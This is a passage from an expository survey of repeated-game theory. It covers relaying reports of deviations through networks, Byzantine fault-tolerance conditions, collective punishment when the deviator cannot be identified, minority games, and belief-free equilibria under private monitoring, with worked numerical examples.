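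6. At the end of a block, an uninformed player accepts a report if the same neighbour sent it in n − 1 rounds and no other neighbour delivered a valid complaint in time. A complaint is valid if it contains the random number that came with the first of those n − 1 messages.

Benso calls the random numbers authentication keys, but the players need not share secrets in advance. A number works like a key because only the sender's neighbours hear it. If it reaches a player from the other side of the ring, one of those neighbours must have complained.

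The ring of four has one block of five rounds, and player 3 needs to receive the same report three times. Suppose player 2 falsely claims that player 1 deviated in round 10.

| Round | Player 2 to players 1 and 3 | Player 1 to players 2 and 4 | Player 4 to players 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "Player 1, round 10"; number 0.417 | No valid complaint | No valid complaint |
| 12 | Same report; number 0.882 | Player 2 lied in round 11: 0.417 | No valid complaint |
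| 13 | Same report; number 0.059 | Player 2 lied in round 12: 0.882 | Player 2 lied in round 11: 0.417 |

In round 13, player 3 receives the false report for the third time, but also learns from player 4 the number that came with the first one. Player 4 is not player 2's neighbour, so the number must have come from player 1, and player 3 rejects the report. Player 2 cannot rely on anyone else to block the complaint, because only one player lies in each round. If player 2 keeps lying, complaints about the later messages also arrive in time.

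Suppose player 1 really did deviate and player 4 stays silent. Player 3 still hears the report from player 2, and player 4 cannot discredit it without knowing player 2's random numbers. To keep the news from player 3, players 2 and 4 would each have to withhold it in at least three of the five rounds, which would take at least six lies when at most five are possible.

However, player 1 could interfere, because it hears the random numbers of both witnesses. In rounds 12, 13 and 14, a guilty player 1 could send player 2's numbers to player 4 and player 4's numbers to player 2, as if both witnesses had lied. The witnesses would pass these complaints on, and player 3 would reject both true reports.

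Laclau and colleagues' version for a ring of four prevents this with an added rule that the receiver accepts anything both neighbours report in the same round. Whenever player 1 lies, players 2 and 4 are honest, so player 3 hears the same report from both.

Benso's written protocol lacks such a rule. The proof that every block informs at least one new player counts lies separately for the player behind each witness. But immediately after a deviation, the deviator is the player behind both witnesses. This gap can probably be fixed. Laclau and colleagues prove that messages can get through reliably in any network with two separate routes, even if the original sender lies after the first round. But their players know when the transmission starts, so their proof does not directly cover Benso's setting.

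### Punishment, rewards and delay

According to Benso, every player knows the deviator's name after at most

L = 1 + (n − 3)(2n − 3)

rounds. They may learn it at different times, but they all know the round of the deviation and start the punishment L + 1 rounds after it. In the ring of four, L is 6, so a deviation in round 10 leads to punishment from round 17 on.

The punishment and reward phases follow Fudenberg and Maskin. Some punishers may have to randomise between several actions, and they might be tempted to choose the one they like best. To make them indifferent between these actions, their later payoffs depend on which ones they took. Everyone therefore has to know what the punishers did, so at the start of the reward phase the players spend another L rounds reporting their neighbours' actions during the punishment, using the same protocol.

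L grows with the square of the ring's length. It is 28 for six players, 120 for ten and 19,110 for a hundred. Suppose a deviator in the contribution game could go on shirking until the others all responded by shirking for good. With Benso's delay, the discount factor δ needed to deter this rises from 1/3 to 0.85 in a ring of four and to 0.991 in a ring of ten. The delay does not affect the folk theorem, because patient players can wait, but it matters for a group that has a limited future together.

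An intermediary who lies about a deviation faces no penalty but gains nothing, since a single liar cannot change what the others eventually believe. Laclau and colleagues consider this indifference between lying and telling the truth unavoidable if a protocol is to work whatever the intermediaries want. If a lie changed the outcome in a way that hurt one intermediary, it would benefit another with the opposite preferences.

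The theorem covers all feasible payoffs above the minmax levels, provided that the players can raise or lower each payoff separately and are patient enough. It also depends on how the players communicate and what they believe:

- **Group messages.** Players can broadcast to any subset of their neighbours, and the recipients know who else received the message. In the example, player 3 takes player 2's report seriously only because player 1 heard it too and could object. Laclau and colleagues note that if players can only send private messages, reliable transmission is impossible even in the ring of four. If they can only address all their neighbours at once, it is impossible in some other networks with two routes.
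- **One deviation at a time.** A player who sees something that a series of single deviations could explain believes that explanation. If two players must have deviated in the same round, the strategy no longer tries to find out who did. Players who notice this simply do what is best for them in the current round.

The first assumption is realistic for people who can hold meetings or use group chats. Laclau and colleagues see their result as an argument for matrix organisation, in which employees report to several independent managers. They also acknowledge that their protocol is demanding. For a network with three routes of two intermediaries each, it takes 28 rounds and more than a hundred meetings.

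### Several liars at once

If player 1 deviates in the ring and player 4 lies in every round to protect player 1, Benso's protocol can still inform player 3. The protocol may fail if player 2 also lies in some of those rounds. Computer scientists have long studied networks with several faulty members. They call faulty members Byzantine if they may behave in any way, including coordinating their lies.

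Danny Dolev's classic result, as stated in Nesterenko and Tixeuil's *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, is that with up to k faulty members, the honest ones can reach agreement if and only if the network is (2k + 1)-connected and has at least 3k + 1 members. A network is (2k + 1)-connected if removing any 2k members leaves it in one piece.

*Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks (Extended version)* (2021) explains why the first condition is sufficient for messages to get through. In a network that meets this condition, any two members are connected by at least 2k + 1 routes that share nobody in between. At most k of these routes contain a faulty member, so an honest sender's message arrives unaltered by at least k + 1. A false version can arrive by at most k separate routes, so the recipient can trust any version that arrives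 by k + 1.

The second condition is needed because the sender may be faulty too. Suppose three members are all linked and one is faulty. Member 1 tells member 3 not to punish, but member 2 reports that member 1 said to punish. Member 3 cannot tell whether member 1 gave two different instructions or member 2 is misquoting member 1. With a fourth member, the honest ones can compare enough accounts to agree.

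Dolev's conditions assume private messages, but liars can do less harm if all their neighbours hear the same message. *Partition Detection in Byzantine Networks* (2024) reports that the connectivity then has to exceed only 3k/2, rounded down. A condition on each member's number of neighbours replaces the minimum number of members.

| Faulty members | Connectivity needed with private messages | Members needed with private messages | Connectivity needed if all neighbours hear the same message |
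|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 21 | 31 | 16 |

These requirements call for many links, because every member needs at least as many neighbours as the required connectivity. With private messages and two faulty members, a group of seven needs at least 18 of its 21 possible links.

Reporting a deviation is slightly easier than delivering an arbitrary message, because the deviator is one of the faulty members. If there are k faulty members, players can believe an accusation that arrives by k + 1 routes with only the accused in common, since k liars cannot produce that many routes for a false accusation. When the accusation is true, the deviator has at most k − 1 accomplices, so 2k separate routes are enough to leave k + 1 without an accomplice. With one faulty member, the network must be 2-connected, as in Renault and Tomala's theorem. Benso conjectures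 that a modified protocol would also need a 2k-connected network to cope with k deviators in each round.

Detecting that something is wrong is easier still. Nesterenko and Tixeuil study members who start out knowing only their neighbours and try to map the whole network without cryptography. The network's connectivity must exceed 2k for every honest member to end up with a correct map whatever the k faulty members do, but it must exceed only k for at least one honest member to notice a fault whenever the mapping fails.

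*On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* (2025) notes that cryptography also lowers the requirements, because intermediaries can then block messages but not forge them.

If the faulty members change from round to round, the known guarantees require many more links. *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network* (2017) shows that, without authentication, a connectivity of ten times the number of faulty members per round is sufficient for agreement, but not that it is necessary. For a single liar per round, Laclau and colleagues require only two routes, using group messages and random numbers.

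Renault and Tomala's *Probabilistic reliability and privacy of communication using multicast in general neighbor networks* (2007) extends their earlier work from one deviator to k. Each player sends every message to all of their neighbours. Matthew Franklin and Rebecca Wright had already solved the case in which the routes are so far apart that no player is next to two of them. In that case, communication is reliable exactly when there are more routes than faulty players, so k + 1 routes are enough instead of 2k + 1. Renault and Tomala find the exact condition for reliable communication in networks of any shape.

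Renault and Tomala's method compares every possible group of liars with every other. Suppose the message is either "player 1 deviated" or "nobody deviated". For any two groups T and T′, the recipient must be able to distinguish the case where player 1 deviated and T is lying from the case where nobody deviated and T′ is lying. Renault and Tomala prove that reliable communication is possible if and only if the recipient can do this for every pair of groups. The players then run a separate protocol for each pair, one after another. The recipient accepts "player 1 deviated" if, for some group T, every comparison with a group T′ favours the case where player 1 deviated and T is lying.

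This can take a long time. In a network of twelve players, any of ten could lie about a message between the other two. If at most two of them lie, there are 56 possible groups of liars, counting the empty group, and so 56 × 56 = 3,136 protocols to run. The recipient can make the chance of error as small as desired but in general cannot eliminate it.

These results treat liars as adversaries without payoffs and assume that honest members follow the protocol whether or not it benefits them. A folk theorem would also have to give the honest members a reason to pass on reports and carry out punishments when several others may deviate together. Benso leaves open even which notion of equilibrium suits such groups.

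## Punishing every suspect when the deviator is unknown

In some groups, everyone learns that somebody deviated, but no protocol can identify the deviator because the evidence fits two or more players equally well. If the group does nothing, the deviator keeps the gain. The group therefore needs a single response that would deter each of the suspects from deviating.

In *Nash equilibria of repeated games with observable payoff vectors*, Tomala (1999) designed collective punishments of this kind for games in which every player sees everyone's payoffs. A profitable deviation always shows up in those payoffs, but they may not reveal who deviated. In *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring*, Renault and Tomala (2004) worked out what collective punishments can achieve in any repeated game with a mediator.

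### Two accusations that cancel out

A three-player example in Renault and Tomala's 2011 survey shows the harm of not knowing who deviated. Players 1 and 2 each choose whether to hold back or grab. Player 3 can stay neutral, favour player 1 or favour player 2. The table gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2, in that order. Player 3 always gets 0.

| | Player 3 neutral, player 2 holds back | Player 3 neutral, player 2 grabs | Player 3 favours player 1 | Player 3 favours player 2 |
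|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 holds back | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 grabs | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

Player 3 can hold player 1 or player 2 to 0 by favouring the other. Suppose players 1 and 2 agree to hold back in half the rounds and grab in the rest, while player 3 stays neutral. Each then averages 0.5. Under perfect monitoring, patient players could sustain this agreement, because 0.5 is more than the 0 to which player 3 could hold a deviator.

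Now suppose that players 1 and 2 see each other's actions but player 3 sees nothing. After every round, players 1 and 2 report to a mediator, who privately tells player 3 what to do. Either of them can grab in every round and always report that the other one grabbed. In a round in which both should have held back, the mediator hears the following:

| Deviator | Player 1's report | Player 2's report |
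|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | "Player 2 grabbed" (false) | "Player 1 grabbed" (true) |
| Player 2 | "Player 2 grabbed" (true) | "Player 1 grabbed" (false) |

The reports are the same in both cases, and they stay the same in every later round. Player 3 therefore behaves in the same way whoever is guilty. Let n be the share of rounds in which player 3 stays neutral, and let a and b be the shares in which player 3 favours player 1 and player 2. A player who always grabs gets at least 1 in a neutral round, 2 when favoured and 0 when the other is favoured. So

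- player 1 averages at least n + 2a by deviating, and
- player 2 averages at least n + 2b by deviating.

These amounts add up to 2n + 2a + 2b = 2. If the agreement gives players 1 and 2 a total of less than 2, at least one of them gains by deviating. The agreement that gives them 0.5 each therefore fails, although player 3 could easily punish either of them alone. Removing the mediator would not help, since a mediator can reproduce anything the players could arrange without one.

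An agreement can sustain any feasible payoffs that add up to 2 or more. Suppose it gives player 1 an average of 1.6 and player 2 an average of 0.8. Once a report differs from the mediator's recommendation, player 3 chooses at random in every round from then on, favouring player 1 with probability 0.7 and player 2 with probability 0.3. Player 1 then averages 1.4 and player 2 averages 0.6, whatever they do. Both are worse off than under the agreement, so neither wants to grab out of turn or make a false accusation.

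The mutual watching is still worth something, even though the accusations cancel out. With a mediator, the total that players 1 and 2 can get in equilibrium depends on monitoring as follows:

| Monitoring | Possible totals for players 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees all actions | 0 to 3 |
| Players 1 and 2 see each other, player 3 sees nothing | 2 to 3 |
| Nobody sees anything | Exactly 2 |

A total of 3 requires one player to hold back while the other grabs. Nobody would hold back unseen, but the threat of collective punishment is enough to enforce it. The players cannot enforce restraint by both at once for much of the time unless they can tell who deviated.

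Renault and Tomala point out that player 3 could deter both players, despite the bound, if each judged a deviation by the lowest level to which their average payoff keeps returning. Player 3 would favour player 2 for 10 rounds, then player 1 for 1,000, then player 2 for 100,000, and so on. At the end of each block, the player out of favour would have an average close to 0. This does not work under ordinary discounting, because the two payoffs add up to 2 in every round of the punishment, so their discounted averages also add up to 2.

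### Similar decisions

To extend the argument to other games, Renault and Tomala define a player's decision in one round as a rule for which action to take after each possible recommendation and what to report after each possible observation. An honest player follows the recommendation and reports the truth.

In a group of suspects with one decision each, the decisions are similar if the mediator receives the same reports, with the same probabilities, whichever suspect carries out their decision while everyone else is honest. This must hold for every combination of actions the mediator might recommend. For example, "always grab and report that player 2 grabbed" and "always grab and report that player 1 grabbed" are similar decisions for players 1 and 2.

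Because decisions must match after every recommendation, a mediator can separate some suspects by varying the recommendations. In an example from the 2004 paper, players 1 and 2 see nothing, and player 3 sees one of two signals. While player 3 takes a certain action, the signals are:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays T | u | v |
| Player 1 plays B | v | u |

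If the mediator always recommends T and L, signal v could mean that player 1 chose B or that player 2 chose R. If the mediator sometimes recommends T and R instead, then on those occasions player 1 always choosing B produces u, while player 2 always choosing R produces v, so these two deviations are not similar. But if either player chooses by tossing a fair coin, both signals are equally likely whatever the other does, so no recommendation shows which player is tossing the coin. With the payoffs in that example, players 1 and 2 must get at least 1 in total.

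In *Mediated Partnerships*, Rahman and Obara (2010) also find that a mediator helps by using different behaviour to attribute different deviations. Their condition for providing incentives in a partnership is that, for every profitable deviation, the group can behave in some way that statistically identifies somebody as innocent. This is less demanding than identifying the guilty partner. An innocent partner can receive what the suspects lose, so punishing the suspects need not reduce the partners' total payoff.

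### Joint rationality

The minmax level measures how hard the others can punish one player. Its counterpart for several suspects uses a list of weights q₁, q₂, …, one for each player, that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The weights can be read as the mediator's beliefs about who is guilty. The punishment level for these weights is

l(q) = min (over the mediator's recommendations) max (over similar decisions) of q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ + …,

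where uᵢ is what player i gets if player i is the deviator. The mediator may randomise, and the decisions have to be similar for all players with positive weight. Each uᵢ belongs to a different possible situation, because only one player is really deviating.

A list of payoffs x₁, x₂, … is jointly rational if

q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … ≥ l(q) for every choice of weights.

If all the weight is on one player, l(q) is that player's minmax level when the others can secretly coordinate their random choices, which is lower than the level without such coordination. Joint rationality therefore requires that each player get at least their own minmax level in this sense. If the players in a group can never imitate one another's deviations, every feasible payoff satisfies the condition for that group.

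In the game of holding back and grabbing, favouring player 1 gives a weighted total of 2q₁ and favouring player 2 gives 2q₂. The mediator can choose the smaller of the two, and the deviation in which the guilty player always grabs rules out anything lower. So l(q) is twice the smaller weight. With equal weights, the condition becomes

½x₁ + ½x₂ ≥ 1,

which is the bound of 2. With any other weights, the requirement follows from this one and the minmax levels.

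With only two players, joint rationality again adds nothing to the minmax levels, because each can hold the other down at the same time.

### Adjusting the punishment to the evidence

In the game above, player 3 can use the same random mix forever. In other games, a group can punish more severely if it adjusts the punishment to what it observes. Renault and Tomala illustrate this with a game in which player 3 observes players 1 and 2 but cannot tell their deviations apart.

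Suppose that one of them has deviated and that player 3 now chooses between two actions, W and E, in every round. The guilty player, who cannot see this choice, decides whether to set off an alarm. The innocent one follows the mediator's recommendation. The guilty player's payoff depends on who it is:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Player 3 chooses W | 0 for either suspect | 0 for player 1, 1 for player 2 |
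| Player 3 chooses E | 1 for player 1, 0 for player 2 | 0 for either suspect |

If player 3 always chooses W with the same probability p, a guilty player 1 can avoid the alarm and average 1 − p, while a guilty player 2 can set it off every time and average p. At least one of them can therefore average 0.5 or more. The mediator can still hold both to 0.25, because it can infer from the alarms how the guilty player is behaving, though not who it is.

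The method comes from David Blackwell's work of 1956 on approachability. Blackwell studied games in which a player keeps several running averages and wants to push all of them towards a target at once. Here the mediator keeps an account for each suspect. After every round, it enters what that suspect would have earned if guilty, which it can work out from the alarm and player 3's action. It then compares each average with 0.25:

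- If only player 1's average is too high, player 3 chooses W, which gives a guilty player 1 nothing.
- If only player 2's is too high, player 3 chooses E.
- If both are too high, the probability of W is player 1's share of the total excess.

Suppose player 1's average is 0.45 and player 2's is 0.30, which exceed the target of 0.25 by 0.20 and 0.05. Player 3 then chooses W with probability 0.8. If there is no alarm, player 1's account gains 0.2 on average and player 2's gains nothing. If there is an alarm, player 2's account gains 0.8 on average and player 1's gains nothing. Weighting these gains by the players' shares of the excess, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.16 in either case. This is below the target, so the new entry tends to reduce the overall excess whatever the guilty player does. With other shares s and 1 − s, the weighted gain is s(1 − s), which is never above 0.25, so in the long run neither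 suspect can average more than the target.

The gain from adjusting is considerable. A fixed mix can only protect agreements that give players 1 and 2 at least 1 between them. With an adjusted one, it is enough that

√x₁ + √x₂ ≥ 1,

which allows 0.25 each, or 0.36 for one and 0.16 for the other.

Blackwell's general condition is that for every weighting of the accounts, there is a move that keeps the weighted total of the new entries at or below the weighted total of the targets, whatever the opponent does. If the targets are the payoffs under the agreement, this condition is the same as joint rationality.

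### What the theorem covers

Renault and Tomala prove that, with a mediator, the equilibrium payoffs of any repeated game are exactly the feasible payoffs that

1. the players can produce in a way that leaves nobody with a profitable undetectable deviation, and
2. are jointly rational.

The proof replaces the players with two opponents, a mediator and a cheater. Chance picks the player whom the cheater will control, and only the cheater learns who it is. The mediator needs one strategy that holds the cheater to x₁ if the cheater controls player 1, to x₂ if the cheater controls player 2, and so on. In 1975 Elon Kohlberg used Blackwell's method to show when such a strategy exists. If a report rules out one suspect, the mediator can drop that suspect and concentrate on the others.

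Until it detects a deviation, the mediator mostly recommends the agreed actions but occasionally recommends others as a test. When signals are noisy, it divides the game into blocks and compares the frequency of each report with the frequency expected from honest players. In the construction that Renault and Tomala sketch, block m lasts m¹⁰ rounds and the mediator tolerates a discrepancy of 1/m. A larger discrepancy triggers a collective punishment that lasts until the end of block m², after which the agreement resumes. If everyone is honest, false alarms eventually stop, so they do not affect the long-run average. The construction shows what is possible, but it is impractical because block 10 alone takes ten billion rounds.

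The theorem uses long-run averages, so it leaves out losses that arise when players discount, such as the team's loss of g·p/(q − p) from false alarms. With discounting, the theorem's two conditions are necessary for every discount factor, with or without a mediator. They are sufficient only for an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. For any such ε, players who are patient enough can come as close as they like to the payoffs in question.

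*Repeated games with public deterministic monitoring* (Laclau and Tomala, 2017) gives an exact result for patient players who all see the same noiseless signal and do not randomise. The two conditions are again joint rationality and the absence of profitable undetectable deviations. The equilibria are perfect, so players are willing to carry out the punishments. Laclau and Tomala combine Blackwell's method with later rewards, much as Fudenberg and Maskin combined minmax punishment with bonuses.

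In *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information*, Heller, Solan and Tomala prove that three or more players who always have the same information can replace the mediator with cheap talk. This result does not cover the first example, where players 1 and 2 see things that player 3 does not. In their 2011 survey, Renault and Tomala describe the general problem without a mediator as open, though their theorem still limits what players can achieve without one.

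### When attribution sets no limit

Whether joint rationality excludes an agreement depends on the payoffs, which the designer of a monitoring system may not know. Renault and Tomala give a sufficient condition for a guarantee that works for any payoffs. If decisions by two different players are similar only when both players are taking exactly the actions recommended to them, then a group with a mediator can sustain every feasible payoff that gives each player at least the minmax level.

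The condition allows the players to lie. If two of them see the same coin toss and report different results, one must be lying, and the mediator will never know which. But as long as both took the recommended actions, neither gained anything from the lie, and the mediator can ignore it.

The condition also rules out undetectable deviations. Such a deviation would produce the same reports as honest play, and therefore the same reports as when any other player is honest. Under the condition, a player who produces those reports must be taking the recommended actions, so they have not deviated.

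Ben-Porath and Kahneman's condition of two observers for each player is enough when signals have no noise. Renault and Tomala leave open exactly which signals are necessary when there are three or more players.

**Separate rooms.** Suppose the players sit in several rooms, and each sees only what the others in the same room do. Everyone can report to the mediator. What the group can enforce depends on how many players share a room:

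- An agreement can only ask a player who is alone for a best reply, as in the closed room described earlier.
- In a room of two, each can accuse the other and nobody else can say who is right. For any deviation by one and any deviation by the other, there are false reports that make them look the same. The payoffs of these two players must therefore satisfy joint rationality as a pair.
- In a room of three or more, every action has at least two witnesses. A single liar contradicts all the others in the room, and the mediator can tell who deviated.

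Suspicion never extends from one room to another, because a player in one room cannot imitate what honest witnesses in another would report.

In the first example, players 1 and 2 share a room and player 3 sits alone. If a fourth player with no stake in the outcome joined players 1 and 2, the bound of 2 would disappear, and the agreement that gives them 0.5 each would be enforceable. The fourth player would only have to watch and report.

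In the one-way ring of three described earlier, player 2 watches player 1, player 3 watches player 2, and player 1 watches player 3, so each deviation has only one witness. If the players can all report to a mediator, they no longer need the separate routes that a 2-connected network provides, but each deviation still has only one witness.

If player 2 accuses player 1, either player 1 took a forbidden action or player 2 is following the recommendations and telling a lie. Unlike two players in a room, they cannot accuse each other, because player 1 does not see player 2. The mediator needs a response that

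- holds player 1 down even if player 1 replies as well as possible, and
- does not reward player 2 for an invented accusation.

Punishing both player 1 and player 2 is easy if punishing player 1 also hurts player 2 enough, but it is not easy with the payoffs of the first example. Favouring player 2 holds player 1 to 0 but gives player 2 a payoff of 2, which player 2 could then get by lying. Equal weights on players 1 and 2 give a punishment level of 1, so their payoffs must again total at least 2. The mediator never has to suspect all three players at once. For example, if player 2 accuses player 1, the mediator can rule out player 3, because nothing player 3 does can change what an honest player 2 reports about player 1.

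### A punishment that finds its own target

A group that cannot identify deviators may still be able to enforce every feasible payoff. In a minority game, an odd number of commuters choose between two roads every day. Those on the less crowded road get 1 and the others get 0. Afterwards they learn only which road was more crowded.

In 2005, Renault, Marco Scarsini and Sergio Scarlatti published a collective punishment for commuters who care about long-run averages. When the announcements look suspicious, everyone repeats what they did on the days that raised the suspicion. With high probability, this splits the honest commuters evenly between the roads. If there are five commuters, two honest ones are on each road, so the deviator is the third on whichever road they take and is punished without anyone having to identify them.

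Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini (2007), in *Discounted and Finitely Repeated Minority Games with Public Signals*, find a different method for players who discount. Suppose three commuters are all meant to take the left road, so that nobody gets anything. One might be tempted to take the right road and have it to themselves. To prevent this:

1. Commuter 3 always takes the left road, while commuters 1 and 2 each take the right road with a small probability.
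2. If the left road is more crowded, play continues as agreed.
3. If the right road is more crowded, everyone repeats that day's choice forever.

A commuter who sneaks onto the right road usually goes unpunished. Occasionally another commuter is there too, and both get 0 from then on. Neither would gain by switching roads, because the left road already has one commuter on it. If the discount factor is 0.99 and later rounds are otherwise worth an average of 0.5 to commuters 1 and 2, they need to take the right road only about 2% of the time to deter this.

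Renault and colleagues prove that the equilibrium payoffs fill the whole feasible set as the commuters become more patient or the number of rounds grows, even though the usual pairwise condition for telling deviators apart fails in this game. The commuters need to remember their own choices. If three commuters base their actions only on the public announcements, they can get only the payoffs of stage-game equilibria and averages of those payoffs.

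Finding out whether a group has such a punishment is not always easy. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* gives the example of wireless devices that learn only the total load on their network, so an overload makes many of them suspects. Bouyer's method tracks every possible deviator and searches for a response that punishes them all. It gives algorithms for several kinds of game in which the public signals determine everyone's payoffs. But if a player's long-run average payoff also depends on the player's own hidden actions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range exists.

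## Cooperation without identifying anyone

A collective punishment begins when the whole group, or a mediator, concludes that somebody has deviated. Players who each see a separate noisy signal and cannot talk may never reach that conclusion together. They can often still keep an agreement, but they cannot enforce it with an ordinary threat.

Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a player's payoffs are:

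| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

After each round, each player privately sees a signal, c or d, of whether the partner cooperated or defected. The signal is correct with probability r. Suppose that errors are independent and that both players plan to cooperate until they see a d and then defect for good. A player who sees d in the first round knows the signal is wrong, because the partner was certain to cooperate. The signal also contains no information about what the partner saw. The player therefore expects the same behavior from the partner after d as after c, so if cooperating is best after c, it is also best after d, and the player would not want to carry out the threat to defect.

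### Keeping the partner indifferent

A belief-free equilibrium removes the need to guess what the partner saw. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, define it as one in which each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the other player has observed so far. Michele Piccione first used such an equilibrium in 2002, to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with nearly accurate private signals. Ely and Välimäki (2002), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved the same result with a much simpler construction. In Olszewski's game, their idea comes down to two rules:

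- After c, cooperate.
- After d, defect with probability β, and otherwise cooperate.

To find β, compare what a player gains and loses by defecting once. The gain is 1, whatever the partner does. Defecting also raises the chance that the partner sees d from 1 − r to r, so the partner is more likely to defect in the next round, by (2r − 1)β. A defection by the partner costs the player 2. The gain and the loss are equal if

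1 = 2δ(2r − 1)β, which is the same as β = 1/(2δ(2r − 1)).

With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and signals that are 90% accurate, β is 0.69. The condition does not depend on what the partner saw in earlier rounds, so even a player who secretly learned the partner's whole history would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and therefore willing to follow the rules.

A player who always cooperates earns as much as one who follows the rules, which makes the equilibrium payoff easy to calculate. The partner wrongly sees d with probability 1 − r and then defects with probability β, so the payoff is 2 − 2(1 − r)β. (This assumes that each player defects with probability (1 − r)β in the first round.)

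| Accuracy of signals | Discount factor | Chance of defecting after d | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.86 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.63 | 1.87 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.99 |

Better signals help much more than patience does. For very patient players, the loss approaches (1 − r)/(2r − 1), which equals the team's loss from false alarms, g·p/(q − p), when the gain g is 1. The method fails if the signals are too poor. For example, when δ is 0.9 and accuracy is below about 78%, β would have to exceed 1.

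In the second case in the table, each player ends up defecting in about 16% of rounds, and three in eight d signals are false. The others mostly come from defections that the rules called for. A player who sees d never has to work out whether the signal is false.

The same method can favour one player. To give player 1 a payoff close to 2.5 and player 2 a payoff close to 1, Olszewski lets player 1 defect without consequence in nearly half the rounds. If it were exactly half, player 1 would have too few rounds left to respond to player 2's defections, and after two bad signals would have to defect with a probability slightly above 1, which is impossible.

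### Three agents and no suspect

With two players, a bad signal can only be about the partner, so the example shows that players can cooperate without a shared verdict, but not that they can cooperate without attribution. The contribution game is a better test of the second claim because each of its three agents has two possible suspects.

Suppose that each agent sees only a private alarm, not its payoffs. The alarm goes off with probability 0.1 if both other agents contribute, 0.5 if one of them shirks and 0.9 if both shirk. After an alarm, the agent shirks in the next round with probability β.

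An agent who shirks gains 0.4. Each of the other two becomes more likely to shirk in the next round, by b = 0.4β, which may set off further alarms between them. Each extra act of shirking costs the first agent 0.6, so the total expected loss is

2 × 0.6 × (δb + δ²b² + δ³b³ + …) = 1.2δb/(1 − δb).

This equals 0.4 when δb is 1/4. If δ is 0.9, β is again 0.69, and with a suitable start each agent averages 0.68 a round, compared with 0.8 if everyone contributes and 0 if everyone shirks. The alarm does not distinguish between the two other agents, and no agent ever finds out who shirked or whether an alarm was genuine. Substantial cooperation in this game therefore doesn't require attribution. According to Olszewski, Yuichi Yamamoto showed more generally that belief-free equilibria can come close to full cooperation in games similar to a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

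Indifference is easier to arrange when the punishment is also what an agent would choose in a single round, as shirking is. It is much harder when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Suppose the two-player game also had a strike that gave the striker only 0.5 even when the partner cooperated. In a belief-free equilibrium, the set of best actions in a given round is the same after every history. If a player might strike in some round, striking must therefore be as good as any other action in that round, even when the partner is as generous as possible. That round can then add no more than 0.5 to the player's average. The players could restrict strikes to a few rounds, but the threat would then be weak. For reasons of this kind, Ely and colleagues conclude that belief-free equilibria cannot yield a full folk theorem in most games besides the prisoner's dilemma, even when signals are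 almost perfect.

### Indifference between blocks

Players can use punishments that lower payoffs more if they have to be indifferent only from time to time. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring*, used this to prove a folk theorem for any finite number of players. The theorem requires that the players can raise or lower each player's payoff separately, and that every player's private signal of the others' actions is almost always correct. (Almost-public signals, by contrast, may be inaccurate.) The players don't need cheap talk or a public lottery.

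The players divide the game into blocks of rounds and arrange themselves in a circle, with each one responsible for the payoff of the next:

1. At the start of a block, each player is in a generous or a harsh state towards the next player. The players announce their states through their actions.
2. They then play a pattern that gives each player a high or low payoff, according to the state of the player responsible. If somebody deviates, they punish the deviator for the rest of the block.
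3. At the end, each player chooses a state for the next block, with chances that depend on what the next player seems to have done.

Suppose harsh treatment lowers player 2's total payoff by 80 compared with generous treatment. Player 1 can then cancel player 2's gain of 4 from deviating by raising the chance of harsh treatment by 5 percentage points. Player 1 is willing to choose either treatment because the choice doesn't affect player 1's own payoff.

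Within a block, the players still respond to a particular deviator. Their signals are so accurate that each can assume the others saw the same thing, and this near-certainty takes the place of common knowledge. Between blocks, the players' indifference takes its place, so a player who misread events in one block doesn't need to know what the others believe before starting the next.

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011) dropped the requirement that signals be accurate. Its theorem holds for all but exceptional signal probabilities, provided each player has at least twice as many possible signals as the total number of actions across all players. Three players with two actions each would need 12 signals apiece, though Sugaya notes that this is more than the proof requires. The journal version, published under the same title (Sugaya, 2022), covers two players.

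When signals are inaccurate, blocks also reduce the punishment that honest players receive. In the team example, the probability of a good signal is 0.9 after work and 0.5 after shirking. If g is the gain from shirking for a round, deterring it by punishing every bad signal reduces an honest player's payoff by an average of g/4 a round. A monitor could instead count good signals over 10,000 rounds and reduce the player's future payoff by 2.5g for each one short of 9,100. An honest player averages 9,000 and rarely reaches the target, so shirking for a round still reduces the player's future payoff by 0.4 × 2.5g = g on average. But an honest player's expected punishment over the whole block is only about 250g, or g/40 a round.

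This scheme goes back to work by Hitoshi Matsushima in 2004. Like Compte's delayed reports, it can fail if the players' signals are correlated, because a player may then infer late in the block that the count has already passed 9,100 and stop working. Sugaya compares this to a yearly review whose result an employee can guess by November.

The solution is to divide the block into shorter reviews. After an unusually high count, the monitor stops counting for the rest of the block and sends the player a message that further effort will not be rewarded. The message may get garbled. A player whose own signals suggest a normal count usually ignores it, because the message is more likely to be wrong than the evidence from a whole review.

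If another player later behaves unexpectedly, the player also attributes this to a garbled message and does not revise its view of the evidence. Without this explanation, each player would have to work out what the others had inferred about its own inferences, and so on. Within a block, statistical evidence and deliberately imperfect messages substitute for common knowledge. At the end of the block, the players report what they saw, so that small adjustments to future payoffs can remove any remaining gain from deviating.

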